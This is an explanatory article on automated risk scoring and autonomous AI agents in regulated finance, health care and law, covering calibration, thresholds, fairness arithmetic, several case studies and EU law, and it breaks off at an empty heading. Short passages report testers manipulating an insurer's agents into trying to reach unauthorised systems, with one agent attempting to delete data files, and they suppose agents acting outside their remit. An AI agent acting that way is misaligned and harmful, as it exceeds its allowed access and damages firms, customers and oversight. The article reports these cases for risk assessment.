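# Automated risk scoring and autonomous AI agents in regulated professions

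## Scores, agents and drafts in regulated work

Automated risk scoring uses software to assign a number to a person or a case, such as the chance that a borrower will default or that a patient will be back in hospital within a month. An autonomous AI agent is software that carries out several steps of a task by itself, which may include opening records, sending messages or moving money. Banks, insurers, hospitals, law firms and accountants use both. When they rank their uses of AI by risk, they tend to put these two near the top and to worry much less about AI that writes a draft for a professional to check. The ranking has more to do with how far an error can spread before a qualified person sees it than with how advanced the software is, since a credit score can come from a formula that fits on one page.

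### What makes work regulated

A regulated profession is an occupation or licensed business, such as medicine, law, audit, banking or insurance, whose members answer to a regulator for their work. They need a licence, such as a doctor's place on the medical register or an insurer's authorisation, which the regulator can withdraw. They owe a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm the people who rely on them. In finance, the regulator's rules often impose a similar duty. The UK's Consumer Duty, for example, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Named individuals are also responsible for the work. An individual auditor signs a UK audit report, and the senior managers regime makes particular executives personally responsible for particular parts of a financial firm. Members also keep records that the regulator can inspect, such as patient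 notes, audit working papers or the file behind a refused loan.

Software holds no licence that a regulator could take away, so responsibility stays with the people and firms that use it. Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, expressed this view in an interview for Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). She said the FCA would apply the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty to AI agents, to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing and make sure that customers' interests come first. A senior manager may therefore have to account for a decision that no employee made, and can do so only if the firm's records show what the software read and did.

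### Score, agent and draft

A risk score is a number or grade that estimates how likely some outcome is. Software computes it from data about a person or case. The score has no effect until a firm sets a threshold, the score above or below which it treats a case differently. The technique is well established in lending. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes how banks score credit with models that range from decision trees, which sort cases through a series of branching questions, to neural networks. Some banks build their own models and others buy them.

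An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans several steps towards a goal and carries them out with software tools. Each request it makes to another program, for example to read a record or make a payment, is a tool call. The agent carries out a workflow, the sequence of steps an organisation follows to complete a piece of work, such as handling a claim. An ordinary script can also do this, but it runs steps set by a programmer, whereas an agent chooses at least some of them as it goes. The FSB gives an example of how this can cause problems even in routine work. A financial institution gives an agent a short, well-defined set of operational tasks and pairs it with a language model that suggests the steps. Because the language model's output is probabilistic, the agent might duplicate a task, do things in the wrong order or act outside its remit. The institution bars it from all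 financial transactions until reviewers have done more testing, including deliberate attempts to get the agent to exceed its limits.

The FSB's glossary differs slightly in describing agentic AI as often making decisions and taking actions "with limited human oversight", which almost makes weak supervision part of the definition. It is more useful to define agents separately from how closely they are supervised. An agent that must stop and ask a person before every payment is still an agent, and the firm chooses how much freedom to give it.

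Human-reviewed drafting is the use of AI to write text that has no effect until a competent person has checked and adopted it. In another of the FSB's illustrations, a large insurer gives its claims adjusters a language model to help with the initial processing of claims. The insurer knows that the model can produce false information and that the reasoning it displays may not match how it reached its answer. A qualified person therefore oversees the output before anyone uses it, and none of it goes directly to customers. The arrangement's safety depends almost entirely on that check, and if an adjuster forwards the text unread, the process is no longer human-reviewed drafting, even though the software is the same.

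The same general-purpose model can write a letter, produce a risk score and control an agent. A firm that approves the model once for every purpose has therefore done little to assess these different uses.

### One loan application, handled three ways

Suppose an applicant asks a lender for £8,000, to be repaid over four years. She enters her income, rent and existing debts in an online form and gives the lender access to three months of bank statements. The lender could use AI only to draft the reply. A loan officer would read the file and decide, then correct the draft and send it. Or the lender could have software score the applicant from 0 to 1,000 and decline everyone below 600. A score of 580 would then mean a refusal, perhaps without any employee opening the file. Or the lender could have an agent handle the whole process. The agent would receive the form, ask for missing documents,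 query a credit bureau, obtain the score, apply the lending rules, write to the applicant and, if the loan is approved, instruct the payment.

Suppose the software misreads the applicant's monthly income of £3,200 as £2,300. If it is only drafting, the wrong figure appears in a letter in front of an officer who has just read the file and has a fair chance of spotting it. If it is scoring, the error is hidden in the calculation. The applicant might get 580 instead of 640, and the wrong score looks like any other. An agent carries the same mistake through the score, the decision and the letter. If the error had overstated her income, the agent might have paid out a loan she could not afford. Because the agent also uses the score, a lender that adopts it takes on the weaknesses of scoring as well as new ones.

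### How organisations sort uses by risk

Large firms sort their uses of AI into tiers, and the tier determines how much testing, approval and supervision each use gets. In draft guidance published for consultation in June 2026, the FSB distinguishes materiality from risk. Materiality is how important a use is to the firm's viability, its critical operations and its ability to meet its legal obligations, including those to customers. Risk is the set of attributes that could harm the firm or its customers. Firms assess risk twice, before any safeguards (inherent risk) and with safeguards in place (residual risk).

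The distinction matters for agents because a trivial task can come with dangerous access. An agent that tidies up documents has low materiality, but if it can reach sensitive data or core systems, it could do serious damage by acting outside its limits. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the FSB's final report, published on 15 October. A large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no authority to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

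The FSB has firms rate risk by looking at a system's autonomy, capabilities and complexity, its access to other systems and sensitive data, the scope of what it can do, how feasible human oversight is, and how heavily staff rely on the output. These are mostly properties of the system. To assign a risk tier, an organisation also has to ask what an error would do. Five factors matter most here: how severe the harm would be, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could reverse it, how fast it would happen, and how likely someone is to notice the error before it takes effect. The FSB's list doesn't name reversibility or the number of people affected, but both are hard to leave out when the decision concerns a customer.

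A rough formula shows how the five fit together:

Expected loss = N × p × (1 − d) × L

N is the number of cases handled before someone stops the process, p is the share of those cases that contain an error, d is the share of errors that someone catches before they take effect, and L is the average loss from an uncaught error after any possible repair. N depends on how many people are affected and how fast the system works, and L depends on how severe the harm is and how far it can be reversed.

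Say the lender receives 5,000 applications a month, a fault corrupts 2% of them, three months pass before anyone finds the cause, and each uncaught error costs £400 to the applicant or the lender. That makes 300 errors. If loan officers catch nine in ten, 30 get through and the loss is £12,000. If the process catches only one in ten, 270 get through and the loss is £108,000. The software and the fault are identical in both cases, and the ninefold difference comes entirely from d. (These figures are invented, and nine in ten is a generous assumption about human reviewers.)

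Reversibility is harder to quantify. The lender can overturn a wrongful refusal, but only if somebody finds out that it was wrong, and by then the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate. A payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. Speed makes both problems worse. When Reuters asked about the risks of agents, Rusu first mentioned "the ability for something to be done at pace". A firm that counts only its own customers in N will also miss harm to the wider system. The foreword to the FCA's *Mills Review* argues that the risk shifts from harm within one firm towards harm across the system as AI moves from recommending to acting.

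The formula also hides rare disasters because it produces an average. An agent may have a modest expected loss through a year of perfect work and then delete the loan records. This is a good reason to rate severity separately and to restrict what an agent can access even when its measured error rate is low. Tiers also don't stay correct for long. The FSB points out that firms often start with non-critical operations and expand use as they grow comfortable with it, so they need to repeat the assessment at intervals, after incidents and whenever they decide to scale up.

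A use that rates badly on these factors has high exposure, meaning that the firm or its insurer judges that errors in it could cause serious, widespread or hard-to-reverse loss. In the EU AI Act, a "high-risk" AI system belongs to a legal category that is narrower than high exposure and carries set duties, although the two terms mean the same thing in everyday speech. Any sensible firm would treat the insurer's file-deleting agent as high exposure, for example, but the power to delete files does not by itself put a system in the legal category. Legal duties also still apply when a firm rates a use as low exposure.

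### How far adoption has gone

Scoring is widespread in finance, and agents are catching up quickly, though mostly in limited roles. The most detailed recent figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth AI survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported the main results. Banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies submitted 196 responses. 105 of these were completed full surveys, which contained the detailed questions about agents.

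Among those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within twelve months. The freedom they gave the agents varied a good deal:

| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement (broad autonomy) | 2% |

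The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can run several kinds of agent. The last row represents about two of the 105 firms.

The agents' tasks matter as much as their autonomy. Productivity and coding agents were the most common. About 16% of firms used agents for automated communications with customers, rising to 34% when planned deployments are included. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to in the coming year. The agent in the loan example does two of those three things, so very few of these lenders would be running one like it today. The lender that declines applicants who score below 600 is much more familiar. The FSB finds that banks are rapidly embedding AI in credit risk and other risk functions but remain cautious about using it for core financial decisions in the front office.

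The Bank and the FCA caution that the results are evidence about the firms that took part, not a comprehensive assessment. A firm that uses several agents has more reason to complete a long questionnaire about them, so 80% may well be too high for the sector. If none of the other 91 respondents had any agents, which is surely too pessimistic, the share across all 196 would be about 43%. The survey also covers only finance, so it excludes hospitals, law firms and accountants.

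Comparisons over time need similar care. The new survey found that 86% of firms use AI in some form, up from 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and 58% in 2022, but the regulators warn that the respondents and the scope of the questions have changed. According to CIO Dive, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, reported in June that 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. Much of the gap between these figures and the UK's 2% probably comes from different uses of the word "autonomy". An agent that issues a routine refund under a fixed rule acts autonomously in one sense, and it would count among the 46% in the UK survey.

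Some controls have lagged behind deployment. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms in the full survey had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and around half reported periodic reviews of their systems. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier.

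## How an automated risk score is made and where it goes wrong

The lender's scale of 0 to 1,000 and its cut-off of 600 result from a series of choices people made long before the applicant opened the online form. Most scoring failures trace back to one of those choices.

### From past loans to a score

The developer starts by choosing an outcome to predict. It must be defined precisely enough to count, so a lender might choose falling three monthly payments behind within 18 months. The lender then gathers past loans that are old enough to show the outcome, together with what it knew about each borrower on the day of the application. It must exclude information recorded later, such as a note from the collections department. Such a note predicts default extremely well, but it won't exist when a new applicant is scored.

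Next, software fits a model, which is a formula linking the facts about each borrower to the outcome. A common choice is logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of default, the x terms are facts such as income, rent and existing debts, and the b terms are weights. The software finds the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. More flexible methods, such as gradient boosting, add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier trees. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in the old data that won't recur, so the developer tests it on loans not used in the fitting, ideally more recent ones.

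Lenders often restate the probability as points. For example, a score of 600 could mean nine-to-one odds that the borrower repays, which is a 10% chance of default, with every 60 extra points doubling the odds. The applicant's correct score of 640 would then mean a default probability of about 6.5%. The 580 she got when the software misread her income would mean about 12.3%, so one wrong field nearly doubled her apparent risk.

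### Calibration and the threshold

A score is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome happens. About one in ten borrowers given a 10% chance of default should default. The lender checks this by sorting past borrowers into bands by estimated risk. If the 2,000 borrowers in one band had an average estimate of 5%, the lender expects about 100 defaults. If 180 of them defaulted, the model seriously understates the risk in that band.

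How well a score ranks people by risk is separate from how well it is calibrated. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every estimate would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged. A lender that buys a score because of its AUROC therefore still doesn't know whether about 10% of the borrowers rated at 10% risk will default, which it needs to know to set the threshold.

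The threshold itself follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. A false alarm (a false positive, FP) is a refusal of someone who would have repaid. A miss (a false negative, FN) is a loan to someone who defaults. Refusing an applicant has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and lending to her has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Refusal is the cheaper choice when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

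If the lender estimates that it loses £600 in profit by rejecting a good customer (a false alarm) and £5,400 by approving a bad loan (a miss), a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, which corresponds to 600 points on the lender's scale.

Those are only the lender's costs. If the lender also counted £1,200 for the harm that a wrongful refusal does to the applicant, the threshold would rise to 1,800/7,200, or 0.25, which is about 505 points. She would then get the loan even with the misread income. Many organisations never write the costs down and instead set the threshold to produce as many flags as their staff can handle. That threshold still implies a ratio between the costs of the two kinds of error, without anyone having to defend it.

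The harm from an error also depends on what the lender does when a score falls below the threshold. If a score under 600 only prompted a request for payslips, a false alarm would cost a few pounds and take a little of the applicant's time. The lender could then reasonably ask many more applicants for payslips, and in her case they would have exposed the error.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When the outcome is rare, even an accurate score produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 claim files, 1% of them fraudulent. Its fraud score flags 90% of the fraudulent files (90% sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the honest ones unflagged (95% specificity).

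| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 15%. PPV depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of all cases that have the outcome. With the same score and a base rate of 10%, two flags in three would be right. An investigator who hears "95% specificity" and treats a flagged customer as 95% likely to be a fraudster has confused specificity with PPV. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because the score classifies 95% of the files correctly, while a rule that flags nobody would classify 99% correctly.

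Published success stories often omit the figures needed to judge them. In one of the FSB's case studies, a regional bank's models identified over 95% of the small-business loans that went bad in 2022, at least three months ahead. This figure is the models' sensitivity, but the case study doesn't report how many sound borrowers triggered the same alert. According to the case study, early contact also kept over 80% of the at-risk borrowers out of default. Without a comparison group, we can't rule out that some of them were false alarms and would have avoided default anyway.

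### Predicting the wrong thing

Calibration and base rates concern how well a score predicts its outcome, but that outcome can be the wrong one to predict. Developers often can't measure the outcome they care about, so they predict a proxy, something recorded in the data that usually correlates with it.

The best-known example comes from US health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that health systems used to pick patients for extra help with complex needs. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those from the 55th to the 96th could be enrolled depending on their doctor's input (Chicago Booth, *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*). The researchers compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients (Scientific American,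 *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*).

Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with about 26% more chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile. The score predicted the cost of care well, but because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also found that predicting a combination of health and cost removed most of the bias without requiring a new kind of model.

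The study's description of that product is now out of date, but any score built on spending, arrests or past decisions carries the same risk. For example, a lender that predicts profit per customer instead of default would favour borrowers who pay a lot of late fees.

### A sepsis score at new hospitals

A model can predict a well-chosen outcome accurately where it was built and poorly elsewhere. The standard test is external validation, in which outsiders measure the model's performance on their own cases. One hospital product shows how large the difference in performance can be.

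Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that estimated each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), using 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the threshold the hospital used, the model raised alerts on 18% of stays, caught 33% of sepsis cases, and was right in 12% of its alerts.

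Part of the gap came from how Epic defined the outcome. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but he objected to its use of billing codes to define sepsis, which he called imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects infection, so an alert that relies on the order may give her little new information.

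Other hospitals have had results similar to the one from 2021. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the original sepsis model covering 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic's models for readmission and end-of-life care also performed worse than the company reported. Its general deterioration score nearly matched the company's figure, at 0.79 against 0.80. A vendor's figure is therefore sometimes accurate, but a buyer can't tell in advance whether it is.

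Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. It beat the original at every site:

| | Original model | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC across the four sites | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
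| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis, at 60% sensitivity | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

This is a real improvement, and the 2021 figures no longer describe the current product, although Epic told the researchers in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still running the original. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied widely between sites. On the model's 100-point scale, it was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed more of its septic patients if it had used Emory's threshold.

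Even the 60% is a little too high. The model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At Michigan, these people made up 30% of the sepsis cases, and counting them as misses would lower the 60% to about 42%. Most alerts are also still false, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. All four sites had tuned the model locally, so the study doesn't show how well it would work at a hospital that installs it untuned.

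### Drift and missing outcomes

A score that passes every test at launch can go wrong later through drift, which happens when the world changes while the model's weights stay the same. The inputs may shift, as when a lender starts advertising to students. The link between inputs and outcome may also shift, as when a rise in interest rates makes a previously safe level of debt hard to carry. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off alerts from Epic's sepsis model because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients so much that the model was producing spurious alerts.

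The lender can spot a change in its applicants within days by comparing this month's forms with those in the original data. A change in how often they default takes much longer to see. If default means three missed payments within 18 months, the lender can't fully check today's loans until those 18 months have passed. At 5,000 applications a month, it will have scored 90,000 more by then. Lenders therefore watch early signs, such as a missed first payment, as a proxy for the full outcome.

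The lender can directly observe repayment only for the people it approved. If our applicant is refused at 580 but would have repaid in full, the data won't show the mistake, and the next model, fitted only to approved loans, will have no examples of people like her. The FSB warns that biased outcomes can reinforce themselves in this way, because they generate new data that influences later decisions.

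Lenders can partly make up for not knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. A lender can buy credit bureau data on how those applicants managed loans from other firms, though this covers only those who found another lender. It can assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with similar records, but that assumption is itself in doubt. The most reliable method is to approve a small random sample of people just below the threshold and see whether they repay. This costs money, and the lender has to be confident that these people can afford the loans.

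Hospitals have the opposite problem, since an alert can create the outcome it predicts. Wong and colleagues used the standard definition of sepsis, which counts a patient only if clinicians ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, and a false alarm can then be recorded as a correct prediction. The researchers acknowledge this risk, and they found that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the new model arrived. That is reassuring, although the old model had been triggering alerts in the same hospitals all along.

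### Why error rates differ between groups

Suppose the lender fixes all of this and has a score with the same PPV for two groups of applicants. If the groups have different base rates, the score generally can't also have the same false positive and false negative rates for both.

Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) sets out the relation:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

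In this formula, p is a group's base rate. FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome who get flagged, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the score misses. In a group of N people, the score correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) people. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Dividing the number of incorrect flags by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the formula.

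Suppose a score has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people have the outcome and the score correctly flags 350 of them. Those 350 are 60% of about 583 flags, so the other 233 are false, and the false positive rate is 233/500, or 0.47. In the group with a base rate of 0.3, the score correctly flags 210 of the 300 people who have the outcome and wrongly flags 140 of the 700 who don't, a false positive rate of 0.20. Someone without the outcome is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

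At least one of the three measures has to differ between the groups unless the prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. More data or a better algorithm can reduce the errors but can't remove this conflict. A firm could set separate thresholds to equalize the false positive rates, but a flag would then mean something different for each group, and treating people differently by group raises legal problems.

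This arithmetic led to a public dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica followed more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, the score had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black people.

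Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given rating meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants rated medium or high risk later reoffended. Anthony Flores and other criminologists made a similar argument in a published response.

Both sides had their numbers right. The recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Putting them into Chouldechova's formula with the other figures gives false positive rates of about 44% and 23%, almost exactly what ProPublica found. The two sides disagreed about which error matters more. The false positive rate matters to a defendant who won't reoffend, while the PPV matters to a judge interpreting a rating. Neither side could settle how closely the recorded base rates matched actual reoffending.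 COMPAS was tested against new arrests, a proxy for new crimes, and if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the recorded gap overstates the true one.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-classification model to select childcare benefit applications for checking. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked. Officials gave the model past examples of correct and incorrect applications, and it scored new ones. One input was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. An official manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but received no information about why the model had selected them.

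An incorrect application is a poor proxy for fraud because honest people make mistakes on complicated forms. The authority still treated many flagged parents as suspected fraudsters. It could stop their payments while it investigated, and it read the law as all-or-nothing, so a small error or a missing signature could mean repaying the whole year's benefit. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. In terms of the threshold rule, a false alarm did enormous harm, and the people harmed had no say in setting the threshold.

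The affair affected tens of thousands of families. The government resigned over it in January 2021, and that December the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory processing of nationality data. The model was only partly to blame. It selected people for a process that already treated mistakes as fraud and nationality as a warning sign. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and courts upheld the harsh repayment rule for years.

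### nH Predict and care after hospital

The best-known US case about a score concerns nH Predict, a tool that compares older people recovering from a hospital stay with past patients to estimate how long they will need care. It comes from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, which runs private plans under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Gene Lokken, aged 91, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Wendell Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026), the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023.

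In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing by both sides' lawyers, the patients allege that nH Predict was the main factor in how much care people got and that the company made its nurses and doctors stick to the tool's estimate. UnitedHealth replies that physician medical directors made the decisions. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, points to internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected number of days. If staff worked to such a target, a doctor's signature on a denial would be weak evidence that the doctor had used their own judgement.

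Press reports often say that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". As Potter explains, the figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Here too, most outcomes are missing. If both figures are right and 0.2% of denials went to appeal, the known reversals amount to 0.18% of all denials. The true share of wrong denials could be almost anything above that. The 90% rate may not apply to the denials that weren't appealed, because people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. Reversal rates are also high across all private Medicare plans. In 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denied requests for advance approval and won more than 80% of those appeals.

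A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The timing fits the patients' account, though other policy changes could also have contributed to the increase.

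No court has yet decided who or what made the decisions. In February 2025 a judge dismissed five of the seven legal claims, leaving two, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. These depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims, so the accuracy of nH Predict is not the central legal question. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, what it was meant to achieve and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The order excludes the source code and the underlying data.

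The case was still in its evidence-gathering stage in September 2026. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies nearly all the allegations and notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September gave the patients' experts another month and told both sides to propose further extensions. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

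### What scores do better than people

The alternative to an automated score is usually a professional's judgment, and professionals disagree with each other far more than they expect. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a test at an insurance company in which several underwriters priced the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. A formula gives identical files identical scores. It also repeats its mistakes, but an auditor can look for them by changing one field in 10,000 files and scoring them again, which nobody can do with a loan officer.

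Scores also tend to be at least as accurate as unaided judgement. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (William Grove and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared experts with formulas or statistical rules, mostly in medicine and psychology. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in a third to nearly half of the studies, while experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The review is old, but its finding has held up. In the 2026 sepsis study, when the new model detected a case, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians ordered the first relevant test or treatment, depending on the hospital.

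Bail decisions illustrate the possible gains from risk scores. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a model to arrests in New York City and simulated bail decisions based on its risk rankings. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released, so they used differences in leniency between judges to estimate these missing outcomes. In the simulation, the city could have jailed up to 42% fewer people with no increase in crime, or cut crime by up to 25% while jailing the same number. These are upper estimates, and real judges might have overruled the score or deferred to it too much.

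A commercial risk score isn't always more accurate than untrained people or a simple formula. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave short descriptions of Broward County defendants to people recruited online, most of whom presumably had no legal training. Their pooled judgements about who would reoffend were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS. A lender offered an expensive score should therefore test it on its own past applications against its loan officers and a formula with two or three inputs.

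## When the law treats a score as a decision or a high-risk use

If a lender refuses everyone who scores below 600, calling the score one fact in the file and the refusal its own decision doesn't settle much under European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are made without meaningful human involvement and have a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. The AI Act sets requirements for systems built for certain listed purposes, whoever makes the final decision. A system can fall under either law, both or neither. This section assumes that the lender in the loan example, which works in pounds, also lends in Ireland, where both laws apply.

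### When calculating a score is a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The processing can include profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. One of the recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the regulation's articles, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If a lender calculates its own score and its software declines every applicant who scores below 600, Article 22 plainly applies.

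The law was less clear about cases where one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan, as happened in the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had turned down a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

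The Court held that a bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The bank would then have to explain the score but generally wouldn't know how it was produced, and the bureau, which could explain it, would have no duty to.

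The Court read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a firm can breach it even if nobody objects. An automated decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. A firm relying on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A credit bureau usually has no contract with the people it scores, so it will tend to need their consent or a national law.

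The judgment leaves open how much reliance counts as drawing strongly, a question that a commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, also raises. In SCHUFA, the reliance was nearly total. If a lender's officers approved a third of applicants with poor bureau scores, it would be hard to argue that the bureau had decided anything, but if they approved one in fifty, signing each refusal might not do much to show that the decision was theirs. The lender should therefore record how often its officers depart from the score, although a low rate isn't conclusive, because careful officers will seldom disagree with a good score.

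### What the applicant is entitled to know

In February 2025 the Court considered the explanation of an automated decision in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, rated her not creditworthy. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

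The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a company in this position must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way the person can understand, including which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor an account of every step in the calculation meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

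For the applicant who scored 580, such an explanation might read: "We used a monthly income of £2,300. At £3,200 you would have scored 640 and we would have approved the loan." She would see at once that the lender had misread her income, which she would probably miss in a page of regression weights. But the lender could instead tell her, just as truthfully, that paying off a credit card would have taken her past 600, and she would not learn about the error. To check the figures herself, she can ask for a copy of her data, which is a separate right under the GDPR.

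A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests in that case. The Court held that EU law rules out an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

### Reform in Brussels and in London

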